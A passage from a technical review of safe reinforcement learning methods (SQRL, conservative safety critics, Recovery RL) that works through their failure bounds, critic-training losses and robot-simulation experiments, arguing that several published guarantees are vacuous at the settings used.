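The second test used a simulation of Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. It practised walking at 0.3 metres per second, then had to learn to walk at 0.4. With SQRL, the robot fell about 5% of the time during fine-tuning, while with plain SAC it fell about three times as often. SQRL also learned faster and more steadily, while SAC's performance sometimes dropped sharply as it tried new and unsafe policies.

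In the hardest task, a simulated five-fingered hand practised turning a cube a quarter turn and then had to add an eighth of a turn. SQRL dropped the cube least often, but SAC performed the task better. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute SQRL's weaker performance to its safety policy, which can be overly cautious. That would be consistent with a critic that often rates safe actions as unsafe.

These results are good evidence that the filter and the extra training term reduce failures. The failure rates of 1% and 5% are below the default threshold of 10%, but they do not confirm the theorem, partly because it limits a discounted sum that plain SAC probably kept low as well. With γ = 0.7, a fall on the second step has a weight of 0.49, and later falls have less. If SAC fell in 15% of episodes, always on the second step, its discounted failure probability would be only about 0.07. SAC would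 then have met the theorem's bound for SQRL without a safety critic.

Under the repaired assumptions, the masked policy never falls, so a robot that falls 5% of the time does not meet them. Its low failure rate must have other causes. The critic may be roughly right where it matters, or it may overestimate risk, or the pre-trained policy may walk well. The corollary also covers every policy during fine-tuning, whereas an average over all of fine-tuning can hide a period of more frequent falls.

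One could test the exact-critic assumption directly by restarting the robot many times from the same state with the same first action, weighting each fall by its discount, and comparing the average with the critic's value. Srinivasan and colleagues report rewards and failures but not this comparison, so their experiments don't show how accurate the critic was.

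## How conservative safety critics are trained to overestimate risk

SQRL's theorem assumes a critic without errors. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that the critic will make errors, so their method, CSC, trains it to overestimate, on average, the risk of the actions that the policy would choose. The critic can still underestimate the risk of individual actions, which matters because the action filter tests actions one at a time.

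### Why a critic tends to underestimate risk

The critic network overestimates the risk of some actions and underestimates the risk of others. Because the policy learns to prefer actions with low estimated risk, it tends to choose those whose risk the critic has underestimated, and the backups carry these low estimates to earlier states.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026) identifies biased estimates of total cost as one cause of constraint violations. In *COP-Q* (2026), a standard algorithm with a single cost critic exceeded its cost limit on three simulated walking robots, which suggests that one critic is not enough to control underestimation of cost.

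Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) addressed the opposite problem in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded data. High values are good in this setting, so the policy drifts towards actions that are rare in the data and whose values are overestimated. The agent cannot try these actions to discover the mistake.

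Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers its value estimates by adding a penalty to the training loss. Kumar and Levine worked on both CQL and CSC.

### What conservative Q-learning guarantees

CQL comes in two versions. The simple penalty lowers the values of the actions that the policy would choose. The balanced penalty does this too, but also raises the values of the actions in the data. Kumar and colleagues prove a different bound for each:

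- Simple penalty (Theorem 3.1): in every recorded state, the estimate for each action is at most its true value.
- Balanced penalty (Theorem 3.2): in every recorded state, the average estimate over the policy's actions is at most the true average. The estimate for a single action may be too high.

They prefer the balanced penalty because training a policy typically uses only the average value, which the simple penalty underestimates by much more. They checked this with neural networks on three datasets from a simulated hopping robot. A variant of the balanced penalty underestimated the policy's average value by 7 to 43 points, and the simple penalty underestimated it by 23 to 157 points. Taking the lowest estimate from up to 20 separate networks, a common safeguard, still overestimated it by at least 2,000 points. These results support the bound on the average but don't test the estimates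 for single actions.

Both theorems assume a table that stores each value separately, and data that include every action in every recorded state. They hold with high probability, provided that the penalty's weight, α, is large enough to outweigh the sampling error from finite data. For the balanced penalty, the required α is roughly the sampling error divided by this quantity:

D = Σ π(a)·(π(a)/β(a) − 1)

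Here π(a) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in a given state, and β(a) is the fraction of the data from that state in which action a was taken. D is zero when the policy matches the data, so a policy that is very close to the data needs a very large α. With perfect sampling, any positive α is enough.

Kumar and colleagues extend the balanced bound to critics that are linear functions of fixed features. For these critics, α must also outweigh the error from approximating the values linearly, and the bound holds only on average over both states and actions. They give a similar result for neural networks by approximating the network as nearly linear in its weights during a small training step. They leave a rigorous analysis of ordinary deep networks to future work.

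### CSC's training loss

For risk, a cautious critic should err upwards. Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the sign of CQL's balanced penalty, which turns the lower bound on the average into an upper bound. Their critic minimises:

α·( −E[Q(s,a), a from the policy] + E[Q(s,a), a from the data] ) + ½·E[(Q(s,a) − target)²]

All three averages use states from the stored data.

- The raising term, −E[Q(s,a), a from the policy], becomes smaller as Q grows. It raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy would take.
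- The lowering term, E[Q(s,a), a from the data], reduces the estimated risk of the recorded actions.
- The fitting term is the usual squared difference between the estimate and the target from the critic's recursion. It keeps the estimates tied to the failures that the agent has recorded.

The weight α sets how far the raising and lowering terms can move an estimate away from its target. The data can include actions from older policies or other sources. Training alternates between updating the critic and updating the policy π, so π keeps changing while older actions remain in the data.

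### Solving the loss for one state

With a single state and a table in place of the network, the loss has an exact solution. It becomes:

α·Σ (β(a) − π(a))·Q(a) + ½·Σ β(a)·(Q(a) − target(a))²

At the minimum, the slope for each Q(a) is zero:

α·(β(a) − π(a)) + β(a)·(Q(a) − target(a)) = 0

Dividing by β(a) gives:

Q(a) = target(a) + α·(π(a)/β(a) − 1)

Kumar and colleagues derive the same formula for CQL, with a minus sign before α.

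The correction is positive for any action that the policy now takes more often than it appears in the data. If an action makes up 5% of the data but 20% of the policy's choices, its correction at α = 0.5 is 0.5 × 3 = +1.5. This raises the estimated probability of failure above 1, so the filter would reject the action. The overestimate is useful here because the critic has little evidence about actions that the policy has only recently started to favor.

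Averaged over the policy's actions, the correction is α·D, and D can also be written as:

D = Σ (π(a) − β(a))² / β(a)

Every term is a square divided by a positive number, so the average correction is never negative. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies D as the Pearson χ² divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

However, the corrections average to exactly zero over the data, so whenever the policy differs from the data, at least one action must end up below its target. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) similarly describes CQL for costs as overestimating the cost of actions outside the data and underestimating the cost of actions in it.

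### When the riskier action gets the lower estimate

Suppose the robot on the ledge can steer away from the edge or drive straight on. In the stored data it took each action half the time, but it has since learned to steer away 90% of the time. Assume the targets are exact and α = 0.5.

| | Steer away | Drive straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data, β | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Current policy, π | 0.9 | 0.1 |
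| Target (true risk) | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| CSC's correction | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| CSC's estimate | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| Estimate with the simple penalty | 0.95 | 0.40 |

(A network that outputs only values between 0 and 1 would return 0 instead of −0.10.)

The policy's true average risk is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.075. The critic's average estimate is 0.9 × 0.45 − 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.395, so the critic is conservative in expectation. But a filter with ε = 0.2 rejects steering away, which has a true risk of 0.05, and accepts driving straight on, which has a true risk of 0.30.

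An action with a 10% probability is almost certain to be among CSC's 100 draws, so the robot would drive straight ahead nearly every time. Its risk would be 0.30, four times its risk without the filter.

The example does not depend on unusual data. As a policy learns to avoid a risky action, that action becomes rarer under the policy than in the data, and the formula lowers the action's estimated risk. The false-safe error can therefore affect the same actions that the policy has learned to avoid.

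Conservatism in expectation suits decisions that use a policy's average risk, such as CSC's constraint on policy updates. It does not justify a test on single actions, which would require the critic to overestimate the risk of each action the filter might accept.

Removing the lowering term would achieve this in the tabular case. The correction would then be α·π(a)/β(a), which is never negative, and the estimates would be 0.95 and 0.40. At ε = 0.2 the filter would reject both actions, and any action that passed would be acceptable. But the average overestimate would rise from 0.32 to 0.82, and the two estimates would still be in the wrong order, so the robot would still drive straight on.

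### Repeated backups and real networks

The example is one idealised backup with a large gap between policy and data. CSC limits each policy update to a maximum average KL divergence (a measure of the change in action probabilities) of 0.01. If all the data came from the previous policy, which chose each action half the time, one update could change the probabilities to about 0.57 and 0.43. At α = 0.5, the corrections would be +0.07 and −0.07, and the estimates of 0.12 and 0.23 would be in the right order.

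But a correction of 0.07 is large compared with CSC's example threshold of 0.0005. An action with a true risk of 5% and a correction of −0.07 would pass the filter.

Repeated backups also accumulate the overestimates. In this smaller example the average correction is about 0.01 per backup. With γ = 0.99, it could add up to almost 1 over a long run. Suppose that the critic puts the later risk at 0.8 for a robot that survives this step, although the true later risk is zero. The targets become:

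- Steer away: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.8 ≈ 0.80
- Drive straight on: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.99 × 0.8 ≈ 0.85

The gap between the targets has shrunk from 0.25 to about 0.05, because overestimating later risk raises the target more for the action that the robot is more likely to survive. Corrections of +0.07 for the safer action and −0.07 for the riskier one now give estimates of about 0.87 and 0.78. Neither action passes the threshold, so the robot takes the one with the lower estimate, which is again the riskier one.

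The filter alone can widen the gap between policy and data, because the data contain only the actions that the agent executed, not all those that the policy proposed. If the filter accepts an action more often than others, that action becomes more common in the data than in the policy, and the formula lowers its risk estimate further. Falls move the target towards the true risk but leave the correction in place, so the error remains. Bharadhwaj and colleagues treat the data as coming from the previous policy when they calculate how large α must be for their failure bound, so their calculation omits this effect of the filter.

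Neural networks do not follow these formulas exactly. With continuous states and actions, the ratio π(a)/β(a) cannot be read directly from the records. A network that raises the estimate for one action also changes it for similar actions, which can partly cancel a downward correction nearby. Training also takes many small steps instead of fully minimizing each loss. The underestimate could therefore be smaller than in the table or affect different actions.

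*Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (2024) reports that CQL often penalises values too heavily, both inside and outside the data. A safety critic with the same fault would flag too many safe actions as dangerous. Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that with a very large α, no action would pass the filter and the agent would keep drawing candidates forever. They therefore stop after 100 draws, and acknowledge that their safety guarantee can fail as a result early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate. They observed failures even with the limit χ set to 0, and attribute them mainly to network error early in training, which their theory cannot precisely account for.

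### The effect of the penalty weight

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried α = 0.05, 0.5 and 5, found nearly the same performance with all three, and used 0.5. In the one-state formula, this hundredfold range would make a large difference. For the robot with π = (0.9, 0.1), the corrections would be ±0.04, ±0.4 and ±4, and steering away would have the lower risk estimate only with the smallest α, at 0.09 against 0.26.

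Several things could explain this. The policy may have stayed so close to the data that the corrections were small at every weight, or the network may have smoothed them out. CSC also caps its estimates at 1, which limits the effect of a large α. When no candidate passes the threshold, only the order of the estimates matters, so raising them all by the same amount doesn't affect which one is chosen.

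The paper reports no run with α = 0, so its experiments cannot show how much of CSC's low failure rate comes from overestimating risk and how much comes from filtering actions and limiting policy updates.

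## The CSC failure bound, step by step

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of failure after every policy update. A larger update raises this bound, and a larger overestimate by the critic lowers it. At the settings used in their experiments, the update adds about 2,800, and the overestimate can subtract at most about 14. A probability never exceeds 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at those settings. In the experiments, CSC still failed less often than the methods they compared it with.

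### A threshold that moves with the failure rate

CSC runs a batch of episodes, called an epoch, and then updates the critic and the policy. During an epoch, the robot executes a candidate action only if Q(s,a) ≤ ε. If none of 100 candidates passes, the robot executes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

The threshold changes from epoch to epoch:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V̂)

The difference between the limit χ and the previous epoch's failure rate V̂ is the unused part of the allowance. With γ = 0.99, the discounted weights of all future steps add up to 100, so each step may use a hundredth of what is left. For χ = 0.03, this gives:

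| Failure rate in the previous epoch | Threshold ε |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0003 |
| 1% | 0.0002 |
| 3% | 0 |
| 10% | −0.0007 |

Before the first epoch, the algorithm sets V̂ equal to χ, so the threshold starts at zero. After any epoch with a failure rate above χ, the threshold is negative and no non-negative estimate can pass. One failure may be enough, since in an epoch of 33 or fewer episodes it gives a failure rate above 3%. If χ = 0, the threshold can never be positive.

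The agent therefore uses the fallback routinely, and the critic's overestimates make it do so more often. In the one-state example with two equally likely actions, a single policy update changed the estimates by about 0.07 in each direction, which is more than 200 times the highest threshold in the table.

In fallback mode, only the critic's ranking of the candidates matters. If the ranking is perfect, the best of 100 draws has a 99.4% chance of being among the safest 5% of the policy's actions. That can prevent many failures, but it does not keep the risk below any particular level.

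### How much one policy update can change the risk

The theorem builds on constrained policy optimization (CPO), a method that Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). They wanted every policy during training to stay close to a limit on its expected discounted cost. Their analysis uses the *advantage* of an action:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − the average of Q in state s over the current policy's actions

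When Q measures risk, a positive advantage means that the action is riskier than what the policy would usually do there. The advantages determine exactly how the risk changes from an old policy to a new one:

J(new) − J(old) = E[A(s,a)] / (1 − γ)

J is the discounted failure probability, A is the advantage under the old policy, and the average runs over the states and actions of the new policy. If the new policy adds 0.0001 to the risk at every step and γ = 0.99, its discounted failure probability is 0.01 higher.

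The agent cannot compute this average before it has run the new policy, because it does not know which states that policy will visit. CPO substitutes the states that the old policy visited. Achiam and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most:

2γε_C / (1 − γ)² × (average total variation distance)

The total variation distance is half the sum of the changes in the action probabilities, without regard to sign. ε_C is the size of the new policy's average advantage in the state where it is largest. CPO also holds the average KL divergence between the two policies to at most δ, which keeps the average total variation distance at or below √(δ/2). For δ = 0.01 that is 0.07, the same as a change from 50:50 to 57:43. Substituting it gives the error term that CSC inherits:

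√(2δ)·γ·ε_C / (1 − γ)²

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because a changed action can lead the robot into unfamiliar states at any step, and such a state can affect the risk over all later steps. At γ = 0.99, the two factors multiply to 10,000.

This result requires the update to satisfy a constraint on the substitute average:

J(old) + E[A(s,a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ limit

CPO solves an approximation of this constrained problem at each update and then checks the constraint using sampled estimates. CSC instead subtracts a risk penalty from the policy's objective and increases the penalty's weight when the estimated risk exceeds the limit. Bharadhwaj and colleagues chose this approach because it works with a binary failure signal. But Achiam and colleagues point out that with such a weight, only the policy at convergence is guaranteed to meet the constraint. When they tested such a method on a simulated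 four-legged robot, the constraint cost spiked partway through training. CSC's proof therefore uses the action filter to justify the claim that each update meets the constraint.

### Lemma 1 and Theorem 1

Write V(old) and V(new) for the failure probabilities before and after an update. According to Lemma 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − ω:

V(old) + E[A(s,a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ)

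Theorem 1 adds the error term from CPO:

V(new) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C / (1 − γ)²

χ, δ and ε_C have the same meaning as before. The other symbols are:

- ζ is the sampling error, the amount by which the measured failure rate falls short of the true one.
- ω is the accepted chance that the sampling error exceeds its stated bound.
- Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the average advantage.

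If the true failure rate is 3% and an epoch has 100 episodes, sampling error typically shifts the measured rate by about 1.7 percentage points, which is more than half of χ = 0.03.

Δ is subtracted in the bound because the constraint applies to the overestimated advantage, and the true advantage is lower by Δ. Δ measures error in the advantage, not in the risk itself. If a critic overestimates the risk of every action by 0.2, every advantage stays the same, so Δ is zero. CSC's penalty can still produce a positive Δ because it raises some estimates and lowers others.

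### Where the proof depends on the critic

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove the two results in these steps, where hats mark the critic's estimates:

1. Every action in the collected episodes passed the filter, so Q̂(s,a) ≤ (1 − γ)(χ − V̂).
2. The advantage Â is Q̂ minus an average of risks, so it obeys the same limit.
3. Rearranging gives V̂ + Â(s,a)/(1 − γ) ≤ χ for each executed action.
4. The inequality therefore also holds on average, over the old policy's states and the new policy's actions.
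5. Replacing V̂ with V(old) − ζ, and the average of Â with the true average plus Δ, gives Lemma 1.
6. Adding the CPO error term gives Theorem 1.

The fallback invalidates step 1. In every epoch with a negative threshold, no non-negative estimate passes the threshold, but the robot still acts at each step.

Step 2 requires the average estimate to be non-negative. An exact critic always meets this condition, but CSC bounds its estimates only from above, and its penalty can push some of them below zero.

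Step 4 would fail even if the robot never used the fallback. Steps 1 to 3 cover only actions that the old policy proposed and the filter accepted, but step 4 averages over all the actions the new policy might propose, including those the filter would block. Suppose the critic rates steering away from the edge at 0 and driving straight on at 0.30. The filter blocks driving straight on, so every executed action has an estimate of 0. A policy update then raises the probability of driving straight on from 43% to 50%, within the KL limit. The average advantage is now 0.07 × 0.30 = 0.021, which is 70 times the highest threshold. If this happens in every state, dividing by 1 − γ adds 2.1 to the left side of the inequality, which was supposed to stay below 0.03. The penalty in the policy's objective discourages such an update but does not rule it out.

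Step 5 has a similar problem with the failure rate. V̂ is estimated from episodes with the filter on, while V(old) is the failure rate of the policy without the filter. If the policy fails in 10% of episodes on its own and in 2% with the filter, the 8-point gap remains however many episodes the robot runs. The sampling bound on ζ does not cover this gap, which widens as the filter gets better at preventing failures.

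Step 5 also takes Δ to be positive. The theory behind conservative Q-learning supports this for the policy that the critic was trained on, if the penalty weight is large enough. But the proof needs it for the *next* policy, which the update chooses partly because the critic gives it a low estimated risk. In the one-state formula with α = 0.5, a policy that has moved from 50:50 to 57:43 receives corrections of +0.07 and −0.07. If the next update moves the policy back to 50:50, the error in its average advantage is:

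Δ = (−0.07) × 0.07 + 0.07 × (−0.07) ≈ −0.01

Dividing by 1 − γ turns this small underestimate into an increase of about 1 in the bound, which alone is enough to make the bound useless.

Finally, step 6 mixes discounted and undiscounted failure probabilities. V is undiscounted, but the CPO result applies to discounted sums, so strictly speaking the argument can bound only the discounted failure probability.

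### Putting in the numbers

The experiments used γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. The value of ε_C depends on the new policy, so nobody can calculate it before the update. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the bound ε_C ≤ 2. The last term of the theorem then becomes:

√0.02 × 0.99 × 2 / 0.01² ≈ 0.28 / 0.0001 = 2,800

They intend Δ to cancel this term. Setting the right side of the theorem to at most χ gives the condition:

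Δ ≥ 2√(2δ)·γ / (1 − γ) + (1 − γ)ζ

At their settings, Δ would have to be at least 28. But the critic's estimates have a cap of 1. If they also stay above 0, every advantage lies between −1 and 1, and an estimated advantage can exceed the true one by at most 2. (For the same reason ε_C cannot really exceed 1, which halves the last term to 1,400 and the required Δ to 14.)

With Δ at its ceiling of 2 and the paper's value for ε_C, the condition would need a KL limit δ below about 0.00005, around 200 times smaller than the paper's limit. Even that would not be small enough, because Δ cannot actually reach 2. The average advantage of the new policy depends only on the action probabilities that have changed, so its size cannot exceed the total variation distance, which is at most 0.07 on average under the paper's limit. The true and estimated averages can therefore differ by at most 0.14, or √(2δ)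 in general. Reducing δ lowers this maximum and the required Δ in the same proportion, so no choice of δ satisfies the condition at γ = 0.99 if the calculation uses a worst-case ε_C of 1 or 2.

A smaller discount factor helps, but not enough. The table keeps δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 2:

| γ | Last term of the bound | Δ needed to cancel it | Largest possible Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
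| 0.9 | 25 | 2.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 2,800 | 28 | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | 283,000 | 283 | 0.14 |

The actual ε_C could be much smaller than 2, since most updates do not drastically change the risk of any state. At γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400 × ε_C. It falls below 1 only if ε_C is under 0.0007, so the update must change the average risk by less than 0.07 percentage points in every state. The KL limit does not ensure this because it applies to the average over states, so the policy can still change completely in a few rarely visited states.

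A limit on the KL divergence in every state would be more useful. It would keep ε_C at or below √(δ/2) and reduce the last term to δγ/(1 − γ)². That term is still 99 with δ = 0.01, but it falls to 0.03 with δ = 0.000003. Each update could then change the action probabilities by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so learning would be extremely slow.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also convert the required overestimate into a minimum penalty weight, α. If sampling error is ignored, their formula reduces to α > 28/D, where D is the χ² divergence between successive policies in a state. If the policy's probabilities for two actions change from 50:50 to 57:43, D ≈ 0.02 and α must exceed 1,400. The formula takes the worst case over all states, so if the policy is unchanged in any state, D is zero there and no finite α is large enough. Their experiments used α = 0.5, and *Safe Autonomous Racing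 via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* later used 0.01 for its own version of the critic.

This difficulty affects methods that limit each policy update in general. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) observes that the standard improvement guarantees become useless as γ approaches 1, although the algorithms perform best there. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates that the theory allows an update radius of (1 − γ)/(8γ), which is about 0.0013 at γ = 0.99 and zero at γ = 1, and concludes that the radius is better treated as a setting to tune. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) extends CPO to limits on the probability of a high total cost, and its bound contains the same factor of 1/(1 − γ)². Error in the advantage estimates is the main concern with a learned critic, but the paper notes that its bound, like CPO's, leaves this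 error out.

Achiam and colleagues expected the fully guaranteed update to take steps that were too small in practice, so CPO takes larger steps without the full guarantee. They also added a safety margin to the cost, using a learned model's estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. In their tests, the margin offset nearly all of the approximation error, though CPO came close to its limits even without it. CSC's overestimate could provide a similar practical margin even if it does not satisfy the theorem's condition.

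An exact critic allows a much simpler argument and a far stronger bound. If the critic is exact for the executed policy and the first action passes a threshold of 0.0003, the discounted failure probability is at most 0.0003. The ordinary probability of failing within 500 steps is then at most 0.0003 / 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 4.6%. The filter would therefore provide useful protection if its estimates were accurate. Theorem 1 relies instead on an average overestimate and small policy updates, which are far too weak at the published settings to substitute for that accuracy.

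### Total failures and the speed of learning

Theorem 1 bounds failures for one policy at a time, and Theorem 3 adds up these bounds to limit the total number of failures during training. Theorem 3 requires the limit χ to shrink in proportion to 1/√t, where t counts the updates, with one episode after each. If χ starts at 0.5 and every policy stays exactly at its limit, the robot fails about 49 times in 2,500 episodes and about 99 times in 10,000, so four times as many episodes bring about twice as many failures.

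The theorem extends this pattern to the sampling errors. After T steps in total, it bounds the number of failures by a constant times:

√(|S|·|A|·T)

|S| and |A| are the numbers of possible states and actions. The proof counts how often the agent has visited each pair of state and action, because repeated visits reduce the sampling error. That makes sense for a small grid, but all five of CSC's test tasks have continuous states and actions, so the agent almost never sees the same pair twice and the product is infinite.

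Dividing the space into cells does not make the bound useful. With six state variables and two action variables, and ten cells for each, there are 100 million state-action pairs. After a million steps, or 2,000 episodes of 500 steps, the square root of the number of pairs times the number of steps is 10 million. With a constant of 1, the bound would therefore be 10 million failures, or 5,000 per episode.

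The proof also drops a term. Summing Theorem 1 over k episodes leaves:

−k·( Δ/(1 − γ) − √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)² )

Leaving this out is valid only if the bracket is not negative, which again requires Δ to cancel the last term of Theorem 1. Otherwise the omitted part can grow in proportion to the number of episodes, and the square-root growth no longer follows. Bharadhwaj and colleagues write in their discussion that they bound the probability of failure but cannot provably bound the number of failures.

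Theorem 2 bounds the gap between the best possible reward and the reward after T updates, and this bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T. The safety constraint adds a term with a factor K. In the main text, K can be as large as about 5,600 at the published settings. In the appendix, Bharadhwaj and colleagues calculate that the added term is negative for γ = 0.99, χ = 0.05 and any δ above 0.00000001, which would mean that the constraint speeds up learning. In their experiments, however, stricter limits slowed learning. The negative sign depends on the same impossible value of Δ.

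### What happened in the experiments

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated tasks, with episodes of 500 steps and four random seeds:

| Task | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| A point-like agent travels to a goal past traps | It uses up 25 steps of "health" inside traps |
| A car does the same | The same, with harder steering |
| A robot arm pushes an upright block | The block topples |
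| A robot arm pushes a block across a table | The block's centre leaves an area of 15 × 35 cm |
| Laikago, a four-legged robot, walks as fast as it can | The robot falls |

On the walking task, all methods started from a controller that could already keep the robot standing. Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that on tasks where stability is hard to achieve, CSC will fail without such help.

The experiments compared CSC with CPO, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), and an adaptation of *Leave no Trace*. TRPO limits the size of each update but has no safety constraint. The *Leave no Trace* adaptation used a safety critic made of 20 networks in place of CSC's conservative training.

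CSC reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. CPO and the 20-network critic also reached near-zero failure rates, but much later in training. On four of the tasks, Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared CSC's average failures with those of the 20-network critic, the strongest competitor, and found p-values between 0.001 and 0.01. The experiments used only four seeds, but CSC's advantage appeared in tasks as different as driving and pushing blocks.

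A binary failure signal could put CPO at a disadvantage, since Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe it as designed for continuous costs. They therefore repeated the car task with a penalty for every step inside a trap, and CSC still had significantly fewer failures than the other methods. In another test, they gave all the methods 1,000 transitions labeled safe or unsafe before training. Every method then failed less often, and CSC benefited the most.

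TRPO also limits its updates, so that limit alone cannot explain CSC's lower failure rate. CPO adds a safety constraint to the same kind of limit but does not filter individual actions. The comparison with the 20-network critic comes closest to isolating the effect of conservative training, though that critic also replaces one network with many. CSC's lower failure rate probably comes from choosing low-risk candidate actions at each step. This requires a critic that ranks the candidates well enough, but not a large Δ or an accurate risk value.

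None of this confirms Theorem 1, since a bound of 2,800 is compatible with any failure rate. The stronger claim, that the failure probability stays below χ after every update, did not hold throughout training, although according to the appendix it held for most of it. In the experiments, the average failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. If it stayed above 3% until then, the agent failed more than 15 times. The conference abstract by Bharadhwaj and colleagues describes the safety constraints as "satisfied with high probability during training", while the full paper's abstract describes them as "likely to be satisfied".

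## Recovery RL and where its violations occur

Unlike SQRL and CSC, Recovery RL has no theorem about failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue informally that the agent stays out of danger if the critic is correct and the recovery policy lowers the risk. They tested the method in six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot. They also recorded how many violations happened while the recovery policy was in control, which gives some evidence on whether the critic failed to warn of the danger or the recovery policy failed to escape it.

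### Staged violations

Before the agent starts its task, the critic learns from a fixed set of recorded steps, some of which end in violations. The recordings don't need to show the task completed. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In Object Extraction, a simulated gripper must lift a red block out of a group without tipping any block by 15 degrees or more. The researchers guided the gripper towards the red block and added random noise to its movements once it was close.

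| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Image Maze (the agent sees only camera images) | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Object Extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

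The results count only violations during the later online training, so they leave these out.

Thananjeyan and colleagues train two copies of the critic and use the higher estimate, as Keswani and colleagues do. But both copies learn from the same recordings, so they may underestimate the same danger.

### One step of training

After 10,000 training updates on the recordings, the agent begins its task. Each step then goes as follows:

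1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. If the critic's estimate is at most ε, the agent executes the proposal. Otherwise it executes an action from the recovery policy.
3. The agent stores the step in two memories. The memory for the critic and the recovery policy receives the executed action and the failure signal. The memory for the task policy receives the *proposed* action and the reward.
4. The critic and the task policy learn from their memories. The recovery policy also learns, either at every step or at the end of each episode.

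Relabelling means storing the proposed action in place of the executed one. If the robot on the ledge proposes steering left and the recovery policy brakes instead, the robot stays where it is and earns nothing. Relabelling teaches the task policy that proposing "left" here earns nothing. Otherwise, the result would be stored as the outcome of braking, and the task policy could go on proposing "left" indefinitely. When Thananjeyan and colleagues turned relabelling off, the agent rarely completed Object Extraction.

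*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) points out that relabelling suits Recovery RL's off-policy training, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. But relabelling biases the updates in on-policy methods, because they assume that the current policy produced the data.

Thananjeyan and colleagues' project page describes how the two policies interact in the Maze. At first, the untrained task policy heads straight for the goal and repeatedly steers toward the walls. The recovery policy keeps turning the agent back, so it moves back and forth. Later the agent reaches the goal with occasional help, and by the end it needs almost none. The agent therefore depends on the recovery policy most at the start, when that policy and the critic have learned from little besides the recordings.

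### Two kinds of recovery policy

The model-free recovery policy is a network that outputs one action for each state, with no added randomness, because Thananjeyan and colleagues did not want it to explore widely. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the critic's value for that action. This relies on the critic giving different values to different actions, so where the values are all about the same, they provide little guidance for adjusting the weights.

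The model-based version plans using a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. In the tasks without images, this model consists of five networks. When the critic rejects a proposed action, the planner samples 400 action sequences, keeps the 40 with the lowest cost, samples new sequences near those, and repeats this for five rounds. The agent then executes the first action of the best sequence. The planner looks 5 steps ahead in the two Navigation tasks, 10 in Image Maze and 15 in the others. For camera images, another network compresses each image, and the model predicts the compressed version.

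The cost of a sequence is the sum of the critic's estimates along the predicted path:

cost = Q̂(s₀,a₀) + Q̂(s₁,a₁) + … + Q̂(s_H,a_H)

This sum is not a failure probability. Each estimate already covers everything that happens later, so the planner counts the same danger several times.

Planning could correct an isolated error. Suppose the critic rates a dangerous action at 0.20 and a safe one at 0.30, so the model-free policy learns the dangerous one. The planner also looks at the next two states:

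| | Now | Next step | Step after | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous action | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Safe action | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The two correct estimates outweigh the wrong one, so the planner chooses the safe action. Planning does not help if the critic underestimates the risk along the whole dangerous path. The predicted states may also be wrong.

### The two conditions of the informal claim

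Thananjeyan and colleagues say that Recovery RL shields the agent from likely violations if the critic "is correct" and executing the recovery policy lowers the critic's risk estimate. They give no bound on the probability of failure and leave formal guarantees to future work. They add that Recovery RL would share the properties of some earlier control methods if the dynamics were known and the agent had a safe region it could always stay inside, but their experiments assume neither condition.

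When the critic is correct, its warning is reliable, and the short proof for an exact critic applies even with a poor recovery policy, as long as the first action passes the filter. A poor recovery policy only makes the filter reject more actions, because many actions then have a higher correct risk.

Even when the critic correctly rejects a proposed action, there may be no safe alternative, or the recovery policy may not have learned to find one. To protect the robot, the recovery policy must reduce the risk to an acceptable level. An action that cuts the risk from 0.90 to 0.80 lowers the critic's value, but the robot will probably still fall.

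The two conditions are also linked. Because the recovery policy learns from the critic's estimates, an inaccurate critic can undermine both.

The supplement also makes a theoretical argument about reward. If the critic and the recovery policy stayed fixed after pre-training, the task policy would face an ordinary learning problem with both as part of the environment. In practice, both keep learning, so the same proposed action can have different results at different points in training.

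### Successes per violation

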